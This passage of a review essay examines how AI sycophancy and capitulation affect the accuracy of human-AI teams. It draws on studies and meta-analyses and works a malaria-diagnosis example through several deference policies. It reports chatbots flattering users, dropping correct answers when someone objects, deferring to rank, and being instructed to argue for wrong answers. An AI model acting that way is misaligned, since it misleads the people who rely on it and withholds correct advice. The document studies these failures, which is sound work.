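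Flattery seems to matter less than the information that comes with it. Of Conlon and Schwardmann's three measures, the share of supporting considerations best predicted how far a chatbot moved people's choices, and flattery was the weakest predictor.

The rule puzzle offers some support for this. A fifth group used a chatbot that was told to praise participants enthusiastically but not which sequences to show. In this group, 11.8% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those using default GPT-5.1. The groups were too small to show that praise helped, but praise was not obviously the cause of the harm. For the doctor asking about the girl with jaundice, whether the AI's answer still includes malaria matters more than whether it compliments her reasoning.

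**Leanings and answers.** The experiments' results may differ partly because some participants told the chatbot only which way they leaned while others gave a full answer, but none of these researchers compared the two on the same task. In the large experiment, participants gave only a leaning. Someone who leans towards sending a substantial amount hasn't named a sum, so even an agreeable reply can tell her something useful, such as that the money may get lost on the way. If she instead says the rule is "numbers that go up by two", she has given a complete answer, and the chatbot can just show her another sequence that fits it. Bo's students often named a specific fault, and Koyuturk's participants had a whole ranking to discuss.

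People also differed in how well they could judge the advice. Bo's students often couldn't tell whether a proposed repair was relevant. In the large experiment, people read a full description of each task and had to answer two questions about it correctly before continuing. The ordinary chatbot there moved people who had first got one of the two questions wrong further from their leanings (0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 for the others). That difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that people who understand a task poorly, whom we might expect a sycophantic chatbot to harm most, may also have the most to learn from an ordinary one.

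### Retracting an answer after an objection

Most of these experiments vary how far the AI goes along with the user's existing idea. They don't isolate what happens when an AI gives its own answer and then drops it after an objection. The ordinary chatbot in the large experiment was given the participant's leaning from the start, yet 38% of the considerations it raised were on the other side. An advisor that retracts its answer and endorses the judge's may offer her no considerations on the other side, so the benefit that Conlon and Schwardmann found may not extend to an AI that gives in this way.

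Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, came closer to varying whether the AI gives in. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either adapted its position to the participant's or kept a balanced view, in either a complimentary or a neutral tone. Adapting raised trust when the tone was neutral but lowered it when the chatbot also paid compliments, because people found it less authentic.

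People may therefore trust an AI's capitulation most when it reads like a sober reassessment, as the retraction does in the malaria case. But the experiment can't measure how capitulation affects accuracy, because people's general opinions of self-driving cars can't be scored as right or wrong.

*Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) describes an AI that discussed graduate admissions decisions with people and could revise its suggestions as they talked. An exploratory study suggested that this could make decisions more accurate and help people rely on the AI more appropriately. But the AI also identified and discussed where its views differed from the person's, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from letting the AI revise its suggestions.

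None of the experiments in this section tested capitulation itself, so estimates of what a team loses when its advisor gives in still come from combining separate measurements of people and AI models. A direct test would let participants see the AI's answer and object to it. The AI would then keep or retract its answer at random, and the researchers would compare the accuracy of the final decisions. The test would need to include cases in which the AI was wrong at first.

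### Whether people notice

In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, 24 students used both chatbots, and half said they had noticed no difference between the two. Five noticed differences in things like formatting or depth of explanation. Only seven described anything related to sycophancy, such as one chatbot agreeing more or offering fewer alternatives. The students rated both chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable.

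The participants were partly aware of the effects. On average, they said that the corrective chatbot had helped them consider more alternatives and that their program had improved more with it. But some blamed themselves for the difference. One student thought the agreeable chatbot had offered no alternatives because the student hadn't asked open-ended questions.

Some people do detect sycophancy. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions and found users who compared several AI systems or tested whether one gave consistent answers. People who discuss sycophancy online have presumably already noticed it, so they are not typical users. About half of Bo's students also recalled chatbots contradicting themselves to agree, but knowing about the problem in general evidently didn't help most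 of them recognise it while they were busy with a difficult task.

People may also fail to notice that an AI is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that had been told which answer to argue for. When participants never learned the correct answers, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and one that was always right 38% of the time, a difference that was not statistically reliable. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time and the one that was always right 67%.

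These assistants argued for an assigned answer, so an AI that never gives in can mislead people too. Without feedback, participants couldn't tell a reliable advisor from an unreliable one, even after several conversations. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. It had a weak effect in the large experiment, but the two results are compatible because here the assistant could use flattery to make disagreement easier to accept. An AI might be able to use it the same way to keep a correct diagnosis under consideration, though Jones and colleagues didn't show that flattery caused the persuasion.

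### What users prefer

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people talked briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged their views. Asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say their choice understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

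In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared users' ratings with a test of how well an AI keeps correct answers under pressure. They created four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline had no special instructions, one version was mildly sycophantic, and another was strongly sycophantic. The "objective" version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement and keep its position unless the user gave new evidence or a valid reason.

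All four versions scored between 53% and 54% on a general knowledge test without pressure. On a different set of questions, a simulated user repeatedly argued for an incorrect or alternative answer. The objective version finished with 81.9% correct, the baseline with 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic version with 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic version with 8.7%.

Two hundred people then discussed topics such as a four-day working week, each with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, the objective version's users gave it average ratings of 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. It was also rated less respectful than the other three, although it was instructed to remain respectful. People's confidence in their opinion fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the baseline.

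Conlon and Schwardmann seem to find the opposite preference. Their participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though that difference was only weakly reliable. All of these differences were very small. Usefulness ratings, for example, differed by 0.07 points on a five-point scale.

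The two findings are consistent if users are content with roughly as much agreement as ordinary chatbots already provide. Naveed and Fain also found no reliable gain in ratings when they made the baseline chatbot more sycophantic. Ratings fell only when they made it less sycophantic, which Conlon and Schwardmann didn't test. Developers may therefore gain little by making their models more agreeable, but they could lose users' approval by making them less so.

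Current products are consistent with this. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. Sycophancy had not clearly risen or fallen in newer models since 2024.

Naveed and Fain can't tell whether users disliked the objective version's disagreement or its wording, because the instructions changed both. The difference matters for design because a developer could make an AI's wording warmer without making it abandon correct answers.

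The people who gave the ratings also had little chance to benefit from an AI that sticks to its correct answers. The policy questions had no correct answer, and in a second experiment, where 198 people used one of the four versions to improve emails, the final emails were about equally good with all of them. Jones and colleagues found that people learned to rely on an accurate assistant once they could see when it was right. Users might rate a firmer AI more highly if they could see this too, but Naveed and Fain didn't test it.

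## Studies of whether humans and AI together beat either alone

The experiments with agreeable chatbots mostly compared one way of using AI with another. Many other experiments have measured people alone, the AI alone and both together on the same task, so they can show whether the team beats either one alone (complementarity). On average, the team does better than the person alone but worse than whichever of the two is better alone.

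### Averages over many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many experiments tested several conditions, so they provided 370 effect sizes. Each effect size is a Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. This allows comparison between experiments that measured accuracy and others that measured errors or quality.

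People working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone. But they scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than the better of the two working alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 lower). If only measured performance mattered, the typical team would have done better to leave the task to its stronger member.

The result depended heavily on who was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Their example is an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who gave people an AI of the same accuracy for different tasks:

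| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

We can estimate how well people chose between their own answer and the AI's by assuming that their errors were independent. For the hotel reviews, exactly one of the two answers would then be right in 48% of cases. To reach 69% accuracy overall, people must have chosen the right answer in about 60% of those cases. Always following the AI would have given the right answer in 69% of them. For the birds, people chose correctly in about 86% of the cases where exactly one answer was right, compared with 61% if they had always kept their own.

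Egocentric discounting may explain part of the pattern too. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. A judge who gives the AI's advice too little weight loses little if they are better than the AI, but a lot if they are worse.

The type of task also mattered. The combination scored 0.27 below the better party when people chose from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 above it when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain for creative tasks comes from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically reliable. In creative work, a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, as is usual in medical diagnosis, the person and the AI each did the whole task, and the person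 then had to choose between two complete answers.

Most of the AI systems in these experiments were not chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Almost none of these studies were in the earlier analysis, but the results were similar. Humans and AI together scored 0.53 above people alone and 0.35 below whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

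AI agents did nearly all the work for this second analysis, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. When a model from another company rechecked 30 papers at each stage, its decisions matched 90% of those based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full texts, and it found no incorrect means, standard deviations or sample sizes. A bigger weakness is that only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, came with a measurement of the AI alone. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed papers, which are usually published long after the release of the models they tested.

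Medical studies show the same difficulty. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians working with a language model did not always outperform the model alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial that compared seeing the AI's answer first with seeing it second, neither group of physicians outperformed the model alone. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly diagnosed 36 of 40 cases. Most of the senior physicians' answers were right in 23 cases without its help and in 33 with it. The physicians evidently accepted much of its good advice but still did worse than the model.

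The design of these experiments may understate how well people could use AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only 10 papers included conditions that showed people the correct answers. Human–AI combinations scored 0.12 above the better of the human or AI alone with this feedback and 0.17 below without it, although neither figure differed reliably from zero. When the AI also explained its answers, the gap widened to 0.30 above with feedback and 0.31 below without.

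None of the papers varied feedback at random, so other differences between the experiments could explain these results. But the results fit the earlier finding that people learn which advisor to rely on once they can see who was right.

### Combining recorded judgments with a formula

People are often bad at combining their own answers with the AI's, so some researchers use a formula to do it. The person and the AI each judge every case without seeing the other's answer.

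Steyvers and colleagues did this for their 4,800 pictures. In their model, the person and the program each have a hidden score for every possible label, such as "bear" or "boat". The correct label tends to have a higher score than the others, but random errors can give a wrong label the highest score, and the person's errors may be correlated with the program's. The program reports a probability for every label, while the person reports only one label and rates her confidence as low, medium or high.

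The researchers first fitted the model to pictures with known labels, to estimate how informative each judge's reports were and how strongly the scores were correlated. For a new picture, Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each label given both reports. If the person says "bear" with low confidence and the program gives "boat" a very high probability, the formula usually selects "boat". Combining two people's reports this way also beat one person alone, because the formula could select the label from whoever was more confident.

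The theory shows how different in accuracy two judges can be before it is better to pair two of the same kind. Let h and m measure how clearly the human and the machine separate the correct label from the others, relative to the size of their random errors. If ρ is the correlation between their scores, the pair's combined ability is

r = √[(h² + m² − 2hmρ) / (1 − ρ²)]

For two equally good machines with correlation ρₘ, the formula simplifies to m√[2/(1 + ρₘ)]. The pair with the larger r is more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues call a mixed pair complementary only if it beats both a pair of humans and a pair of machines. This standard is stricter than beating each member alone, and it ensures that the mixed pair doesn't win merely by having more judges. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) likewise compares human-AI teams with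 teams of humans and teams of AIs.

Suppose there are two options and the machine is right 85% of the time. If two such machines have a correlation of 0.71, the value that Steyvers and colleagues used for their predictions, we can calculate how accurate a human must be to contribute more than a second machine:

| Correlation between human and machine | Accuracy the human needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
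| 0.33 | 77% |
| 0.6 | 83% |

The middle row uses the researchers' own correlation between a human and a machine. The last row leaves out very weak humans, whose scores the formula would subtract. At a correlation of 0.33, a doctor who is right 75% of the time would help a machine slightly less than a second machine would. She and the machine together would be right 86.3% of the time, compared with 86.9% for two machines. The pair would still do slightly better than a single machine. If her errors were unrelated to the machine's, the two would reach 89.2%.

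Doctors usually have to choose among far more than two possible diagnoses. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, extended the approach to open-ended answers, using 2,133 written cases from an online platform for medical professionals. Physicians had submitted 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses for these cases. The researchers asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to each list the five most likely diagnoses for every case.

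They then matched different names for the same disease and gave each diagnosis one point for coming first on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. They multiplied these points by a weight that reflected how accurate the source was on other cases, then added up each diagnosis's points across the lists. Suppose a physician with a weight of 1 lists G6PD deficiency first and malaria second, and a model with a weight of 1.5 lists malaria first. Malaria gets 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 points and G6PD deficiency gets 1, so malaria leads the combined list.

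Adding one physician improved all five models, although four of them were more accurate than the average physician. The models failed to list the correct diagnosis in 34 to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and an individual physician listed it in 30 to 38% of those cases. The models shared more wrong answers with one another than with physicians. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they rarely ranked the same wrong diagnosis first, so correct diagnoses tended to get more points than any single wrong one.

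These gains may be smaller today. Adding a physician improved the best model least, and current models are much better than the five in the study. The platform's editors may also have preferred instructive cases to routine ones, and Zöller and colleagues regard their improvement as an upper limit on what clinics could expect. A doctor would also have to accept the combined list, and part of the gain is lost if she treats it as advice and gives it too little weight.

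### A second person to break ties

These formulas need past cases with known answers to set the weights. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues tested a tiebreaker method that doesn't need such cases. When a person and an AI disagree, a second, unaided person decides between them.

The researchers simulated the method with every possible pair of unaided people, using 41,809 recorded decisions by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases with two possible answers each. Overall, the method beat giving one person the AI's advice by 4.45 percentage points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The advantage ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 points across the 10 data sets.

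The difference comes from how each method settles disagreements, which arose in about a third of cases. Out of every 100 cases, only the AI was right in about 21 and only the first person was right in about 13. The table shows how often each method settled disagreements correctly. The last column and the bottom two rows are calculated from the study's rounded averages.

| How the disagreement ends | Right when only the AI was right | Right when only the first person was right | Correct decisions out of 34 |
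|---|---|---|---|
| The first person decides after seeing the AI's answer | 34% | 80% | 17.5 |
| A second, unaided person decides | 71% | 47% | 21.0 |
| The AI's answer always stands | 100% | 0% | 21 |
| The first person's answer always stands | 0% | 100% | 13 |

People who received advice usually kept their own answer. This protected them from most of the AI's mistakes, but they also rejected about two-thirds of its valid corrections. The tiebreakers accepted more of the AI's mistakes, but the AI was right in 77% of all cases, so they gained more than they lost.

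On these averages, however, the tiebreaker was no better than always following the AI, though it recovered what people lost by ignoring good advice. It may still be safer for someone who doesn't know how good her AI is, because the AI's accuracy ranged from 52 to 87% across the data sets.

Berger and colleagues explain the advised people's losses with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell good advice from bad from a general readiness to accept advice. The ability is

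d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of correct opposing answers that a person accepts, F is the share of wrong ones, and z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. The researchers conclude that people both discriminated too poorly and accepted too little advice.

The averages in the table point mainly to the second problem. Advised people accepted 34% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, for a d′ of 0.43. Tiebreakers sided with the AI much more often, 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, but their d′ was hardly better, at 0.48. This is only a rough check because it averages over very different tasks. For four of the data sets, the researchers also had to infer the acceptance rates by comparing different groups of people.

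### What the second person adds

Berger and colleagues emphasise that their method keeps human and AI judgments independent. But it also brings in a second person whenever the two disagree, so the gain can't be due to independence alone.

In the running example, the doctor is right 75% of the time and the AI 85%. With a colleague who is as accurate as the doctor and whose errors are also independent, the tiebreaker method is right 88% of the time. If the doctor instead received the AI's advice and treated it as people did in these data sets, she would be right 80% of the time, eight points less. She could gain five of those points without a colleague by always following the AI, and the other three come from the colleague's judgment.

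A real colleague would probably add less than the one in the example, because cases where a doctor and an AI disagree tend to be hard. When only the first person was right, tiebreakers agreed with that person 47% of the time, compared with 75% in the example.

The second person's skill also matters. In the data sets that allowed this comparison, people in the least accurate third did 17 points better with a tiebreaker from the most accurate third than with AI advice. With a tiebreaker from the least accurate third, they did about one point worse than with AI advice. The judgments were equally independent in both cases, so the difference must come from the tiebreaker's skill. The method can still help when the tiebreaker is from the same skill group, as people in the middle third gained 3.3 points with a tiebreaker who was also from the middle third.

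The tiebreaker method can fail when people's own judgments are little better than guesses. In further comparisons, where the AI also explained its answers, the tiebreaker was more accurate than advice in 11 of 16 conditions and less accurate in three. All three involved fake hotel reviews, on which unaided people were right only 51% of the time.

Showing one person another person's opinion doesn't seem to be enough either. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, had 428 people judge whether movie reviews were positive or negative with an AI's advice. Those who also saw another online worker's opinion followed the AI's mistakes less often but rejected more of its correct answers, and their accuracy didn't change reliably. In a second experiment with 516 people, the effects were similar whether the researchers attributed the extra opinion to a person or to another AI.

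These results suggest that the tiebreaker helps partly because the first person no longer decides. A cleaner test of independence would keep the number of people the same. For example, researchers could compare two people who judge unaided with two who both receive the AI's advice, where the second settles any disagreement. The study also used tiebreakers' ordinary judgments of the cases, but a senior doctor who knows that a colleague and an AI disagree might examine the patient more carefully or side with her colleague out of loyalty.

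### Advice from several AIs

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested advice from one, three or five AIs with 348 people in Japan. Participants read short profiles and predicted, depending on the task, whether someone earned more than $50,000, would reoffend, or would want to see a date again. Each person answered alone, then saw the AI advice and gave a final answer. The AIs were simple prediction programs, each right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

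Before seeing any advice, people were right 64% of the time on average. On the income task, their final accuracy was 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one. They were also more accurate with three AIs than with one on the dating task, but not reliably so on the reoffending task. With five AIs, they were not reliably more accurate than with one on any task.

How people used the advice depended on how united the AIs were. These are the results for the income task when a person's first answer conflicted with the AI or with the majority of the AIs:

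| Advice | Switched to a correct AI answer | Kept a correct answer when the AI advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One AI | 59% | 49% |
| Three AIs, all agreeing | 90% | 21% |
| Three AIs, two to one | 46% | 60% |
| Five AIs, all agreeing | 99% | 20% |
| Five AIs, four to one | 80% | 51% |
| Five AIs, three to two | 31% | 68% |

People almost always gave in to a unanimous panel of AIs, whether it was right or wrong, and unanimity made them more confident. A single dissenting AI made them more likely to keep a correct answer. When five AIs split three to two, seeing the advice didn't reliably improve accuracy on any task, and several participants said disagreement confused them.

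Following a unanimous panel can be sensible. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their unanimous answer is right 93% of the time. The programs in this experiment had learned from the same 500 examples, which made their agreement weaker evidence, but it was still informative because none of them had seen the participant's answer. If a doctor tells three chatbots that she suspects G6PD deficiency, they may all agree because she said so, and these results suggest that she would find their agreement very persuasive.

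A panel can also beat each of its members without the person adding anything. As in the Condorcet example, a majority of three independent AIs of this accuracy would be right 78.4% of the time, compared with 73.7% for people on the income task. These programs' errors were probably correlated, so their majority would have been less accurate. Still, to show that the person contributes something, researchers have to compare her accuracy with the majority's, not with a single AI's.

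### The value of advice that can't give in

In most of these experiments, the AI's advice is fixed, as in the judge-advisor procedure. Some of the newer experiments in *AutoAnalysis* may have used chatbots that could change their answers, but an average over all the experiments can't isolate the effect of those changes. This research therefore measures the value of independent advice but not the effect of an advisor retracting it.

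We can still use it to estimate what a judge might lose. If her AI always gives in, she decides as she would have alone, so she loses whatever she would have gained from advice that stayed the same. The relevant comparison for capitulation is therefore with people alone, even though complementarity requires a comparison with whichever of the human or the AI does better alone.

In the 10 data sets, people disagreed with the AI advising them in 34 of every 100 cases, and their final answers were right in 17.5 of those. They would have been right in 13 if they had always kept their own answers, so the advice raised their accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points. The researchers' separate estimates of accuracy with and without advice imply a gain of about 3 points. If the AI had always given in, these people would have made roughly 3 to 4.5 fewer correct decisions per 100.

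The loss is this small only because people rejected most of the good advice anyway. If they had followed the AI in every disagreement, they would have been right in 21 of the 34 cases, and an AI that always gave in would have left them with 8 fewer correct decisions per 100. So the people who make the best use of an accurate AI lose the most when it gives in. These estimates assume that people would treat advice in a conversation as they treated fixed advice, and they leave out any harm from the extra confidence people may gain when the AI retracts its advice.

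## Which deference policies give the most accurate team

There are several policies between always giving in, which withholds the AI's good advice, and never giving in, which repeats its mistakes. Which policy is best depends on how accurate the judge is and on what she does when the AI stands by its answer. We can compare them using the earlier example, in which the doctor is right about 75% of patients and her AI about 85%.

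### Measured yielding rates in the example

The earlier formula assumes that the doctor objects whenever the AI disagrees, and follows the AI if it keeps its answer. Lopez and colleagues measured how often models gave up wrong and right diagnoses when a clinician argued against them. The table shows the formula's results with their rates. The last column swaps the two accuracies, so a specialist is right 85% of the time and the AI 75%.

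| How the AI responds to an objection | Team with the doctor (75%) | Team with the specialist (85%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 75% | 85% |
| Yields like GPT-4o | 75.6% | 85.3% |
| Yields like GPT-5 without reasoning | 85.0% | 88.2% |
| Yields like GPT-5 with high reasoning | 86.6% | 79.9% |
| Never yields | 85% | 75% |

These figures are only an illustration, because the rates come from staged arguments about unusually difficult cases. Real doctors' objections would produce other rates.

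The doctor gains almost nothing from an AI that yields like GPT-4o. GPT-5 with high reasoning helps her most, but it would leave the specialist five points less accurate than she is alone, because it rejects about three in four valid corrections. The specialist would do much better with GPT-5 without reasoning.

A single score for selectivity can therefore mislead. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) subtracts the rate at which a model adopts wrong suggestions from the rate at which it adopts correct ones. The same subtraction gives 0.41 for GPT-5 without reasoning and 0.20 with high reasoning. Ranking GPT-5 without reasoning higher is right for the specialist but wrong for the doctor. The score gives a reliable ranking only when the judge and the AI are equally accurate, because the AI's right and wrong answers are then equally common among their disagreements. *Wavering Oracles* also reports the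 two rates separately, because a model that rejects nearly every suggestion can get the same score as one that accepts nearly all of them.

### A judge who often ignores the AI

Most people don't follow an AI just because it keeps its answer. In the data sets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people adopted correct opposing advice 34% of the time and wrong opposing advice 20% of the time. Suppose the doctor does the same with an AI that never yields. Among 10,000 patients, she corrects about 723 of the 2,125 diagnoses that only the AI had right, and abandons 225 of the 1,125 that only she had right. Her accuracy rises from 75% to 80.0%, so it is 5 points lower with an AI that always gives in. For a doctor who always follows the AI when it keeps its answer, the difference is 10 points.

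The loss is larger for people who use advice better. In the trial with kidney specialists, physicians accepted correct opposing advice 48% of the time. If the doctor accepted correct advice that often and wrong advice 20% of the time, she would reach 82.9% accuracy, and capitulation would lower it by 8 points.

Yielding also has to be more selective for a judge who often ignores advice. With the warranted yielding rate c and the unwarranted yielding rate s, her accuracy is now

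team accuracy = 0.75 − 0.0225(1 − c) + 0.07225(1 − s)

For this doctor, an AI that sometimes yields beats one that never does only if c is more than 3.2 times s, compared with 1.89 times for the doctor who follows the AI. This doctor already rejects four out of five of the AI's mistakes, so she gains little when it withdraws them. GPT-5 without reasoning is below the 3.2 threshold and would bring her to 78.6% accuracy. With high reasoning, it is above the threshold and would bring her to 80.1%, only slightly better than if it never yielded. Even an AI that yielded only when it was wrong would bring her to at most 82.2%.

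### Seven policies compared

The next table compares the policies for a doctor who follows the AI whenever it keeps its answer and for one who adopts advice at the rates above. Two rows reuse assumptions from the earlier model. In the row for yielding to evidence, the doctor has made an observation that settles the diagnosis for 20% of patients, and she reports it. In the row for weighing the judge, she is confident in her diagnosis for half the patients, and 95% of those diagnoses are right. She guesses for the other half, and 55% of her guesses are right.

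| Policy | What it needs | Doctor follows the AI | Doctor often ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yield | Nothing | 75% | 75% |
| Never yield | Nothing | 85% | 80.0% |
| Yield only to new reasons or evidence | A way to judge how strong they are | 88% | 80.6% |
| Weigh the judge's record and confidence | Her past results and honest confidence | 90% | 80.7% |
| Answer before seeing her view, then hold | The facts without her opinion | 85% | 80.0% |
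| Leave the decision to her, record the dissent | A record that someone reviews | 85% | 80.0% |
| Send disagreements to a third party | An independent colleague who is right 75% of the time | 88% | 88% |

The two selective-yielding policies help the first doctor by three to five points and the second by less than one, because the second doctor mostly keeps her own answers. Her main problem is that she turns down good advice, which no rule about when the AI should yield can fix.

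**Always or never yielding.** Always yielding is best for a specialist who would otherwise follow a weaker AI. If she often ignores advice, an AI that never yields and is right 75% of the time would lower her accuracy only from 85% to 84.6%. If the AI is right 85% of the time and adoption rates stay the same, never yielding is better than always yielding unless the judge is right more than about 91% of the time on her own. Never yielding fails badly when decisive evidence arrives, such as a laboratory result that rules out malaria.

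**Yielding only to new reasons or evidence** works well when the doctor tells the AI something it doesn't know. The AI has to distinguish a new fact from a repeated opinion, and current models do so imperfectly. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, gave four small models a note supporting the correct answer after they had answered wrongly. Llama-3.1-8B corrected itself 60.7% of the time when the message called the text a reference note, but 53.9% when the same text began with "I think". The other three models showed the same pattern. A doctor may therefore get better results by pasting in the laboratory report than by describing it as her view. The policy can also fail when a report is false, because an AI that can't check it may accept it.

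**Weighing the judge's record and confidence.** An AI that knew only the doctor's average accuracy would never yield to her on a two-option question, and would always yield to the specialist. If it also knows how confident the judge is, it can decide case by case. The method in *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) fits an AI to one person by estimating where they tend to be wrong, how likely they are to accept contrary advice at different levels of confidence, and how much their time is worth. The AI then gives advice only when the expected benefit is worth more than the time it takes. In simulations with real data, such advisors added more value than ones trained only to be accurate. A less accurate AI can be the better advisor if it is accurate on the cases the person tends to get wrong.

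This requires many past decisions with known outcomes, which a chatbot rarely has. Without them, it may use a poor substitute such as rank, as GPT-4o did when it gave in to the simulated chief of medicine. Silence is also risky if the doctor takes it for agreement, because she would then believe she had a second opinion that the AI never gave.

**Answering first.** Having the AI answer before it sees the doctor's opinion is most useful with models that conform easily. It doesn't protect the answer after the doctor objects, so that stage needs its own rule. The doctor may also anchor on the AI's answer unless she writes down her own diagnosis first. Some commercial tools already work in roughly this order. Wolczynski and colleagues mention ClearRead Xray, used by hundreds of institutions, which advises radiologists after they have made an initial interpretation.

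**Recording the dissent.** The AI tells the doctor that the choice is hers and that it still considers malaria more likely, with a probability of about two in three. The hospital keeps both answers. The immediate decisions are no more accurate than with an AI that never yields, but the record can improve later ones. The doctor who often ignores advice overrules the AI about 2,300 times in 10,000 patients, and the AI is right in 61% of those cases. She could learn this by reviewing the outcomes, but not from a conversation in which the AI ended up agreeing with her. The policy fails if nobody reads the record or learns what the patients had. Doctors might also start following the AI defensively if they feared the record would count against them.

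**Sending disagreements to a third party.** When the doctor and the AI disagree, a colleague decides instead, so how well the doctor takes advice no longer matters. In the example, the colleague would see about a third of the patients. For the doctor who often ignores advice, each additional correct diagnosis would take about four consultations. Berger and colleagues suggest using senior experts, who would then see only the harder cases. If the colleague is right on 90% of these cases, the team would reach 93% accuracy.

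Cost may still keep this method from being used. Wolczynski and colleagues note that having two radiologists read each image improves accuracy but is uncommon in the United States because it is expensive. The method also needs an accurate AI. Across the 10 data sets, it was 10.4 points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice when the AI was right, and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong.

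A colleague can't help settle a disagreement if the AI gives in before anyone counts it. At GPT-4o's yielding rates, only about 64 of the 3,250 disagreements would remain, so the hospital would have to compare the first answers.

Several of these policies can be combined. An AI can answer first, keep its answer unless it receives evidence strong enough to change it, and leave the decision to the doctor. The hospital can then record the remaining disagreements and send the serious ones to a colleague. Always yielding is the only policy that doesn't fit, because it removes the disagreements the other steps depend on.

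### The case for yielding

#### The judge may know more

A doctor examines the patient, while the AI usually sees only what she types, so she may have a good reason for an objection she doesn't explain. But she would need such reasons very often before the AI did better by always yielding. Suppose she is right about 75% of ordinary patients and about every patient for whom she has a decisive observation that she doesn't mention. If she follows an AI that holds its answer, always yielding is better only when she has such observations for more than 40% of patients. If she often ignores the AI, that threshold rises to about 62%.

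Doctors in some specialties might well reach these figures. Even in those specialties, the AI could ask the doctor what she has seen that it hasn't. This would take one more message, and her reply would let the AI defer in the right cases.

#### A persistent AI can persuade people of errors

In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, assistants that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded people 48% of the time, and assistants that always argued for the right one 38%. At these rates, the doctor in the example would still be right 77.7% of the time, compared with 75% alone, because the AI is right in 65% of their disagreements. The higher rate for wrong answers is a serious objection to an AI that argues its case, but its wrong answers would have to be almost twice as persuasive as its right ones to make the doctor less accurate than she is alone.

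For a specialist with a weaker AI the danger is greater. At the same persuasion rates, she would fall from 85% to about 79%.

Learning the outcomes helps the doctor far more than a softer AI would. When people in that experiment saw the correct answer after each conversation, the rates changed to 21% for wrong answers and 67% for right ones, which would bring the doctor to 86.9%. An AI can also state its view and reasons once and then stop arguing, which keeps the information available without wearing her down.

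#### People may stop asking

Wolczynski and colleagues cite evidence that experts spend a lot of time reconciling their judgment with contrary AI advice, and that this has kept organisations from using such tools at all. Naveed and Fain found lower ratings for their "objective" chatbot, which suggests that ordinary users may also avoid such tools.

In the example, the doctor who often ignores advice gains about 0.15 correct diagnoses from each disagreement with an AI that never yields. If she takes five minutes to think through each disagreement, she spends about 33 minutes per additional correct diagnosis. That is worthwhile for malaria, but perhaps not for a choice between two similar creams.

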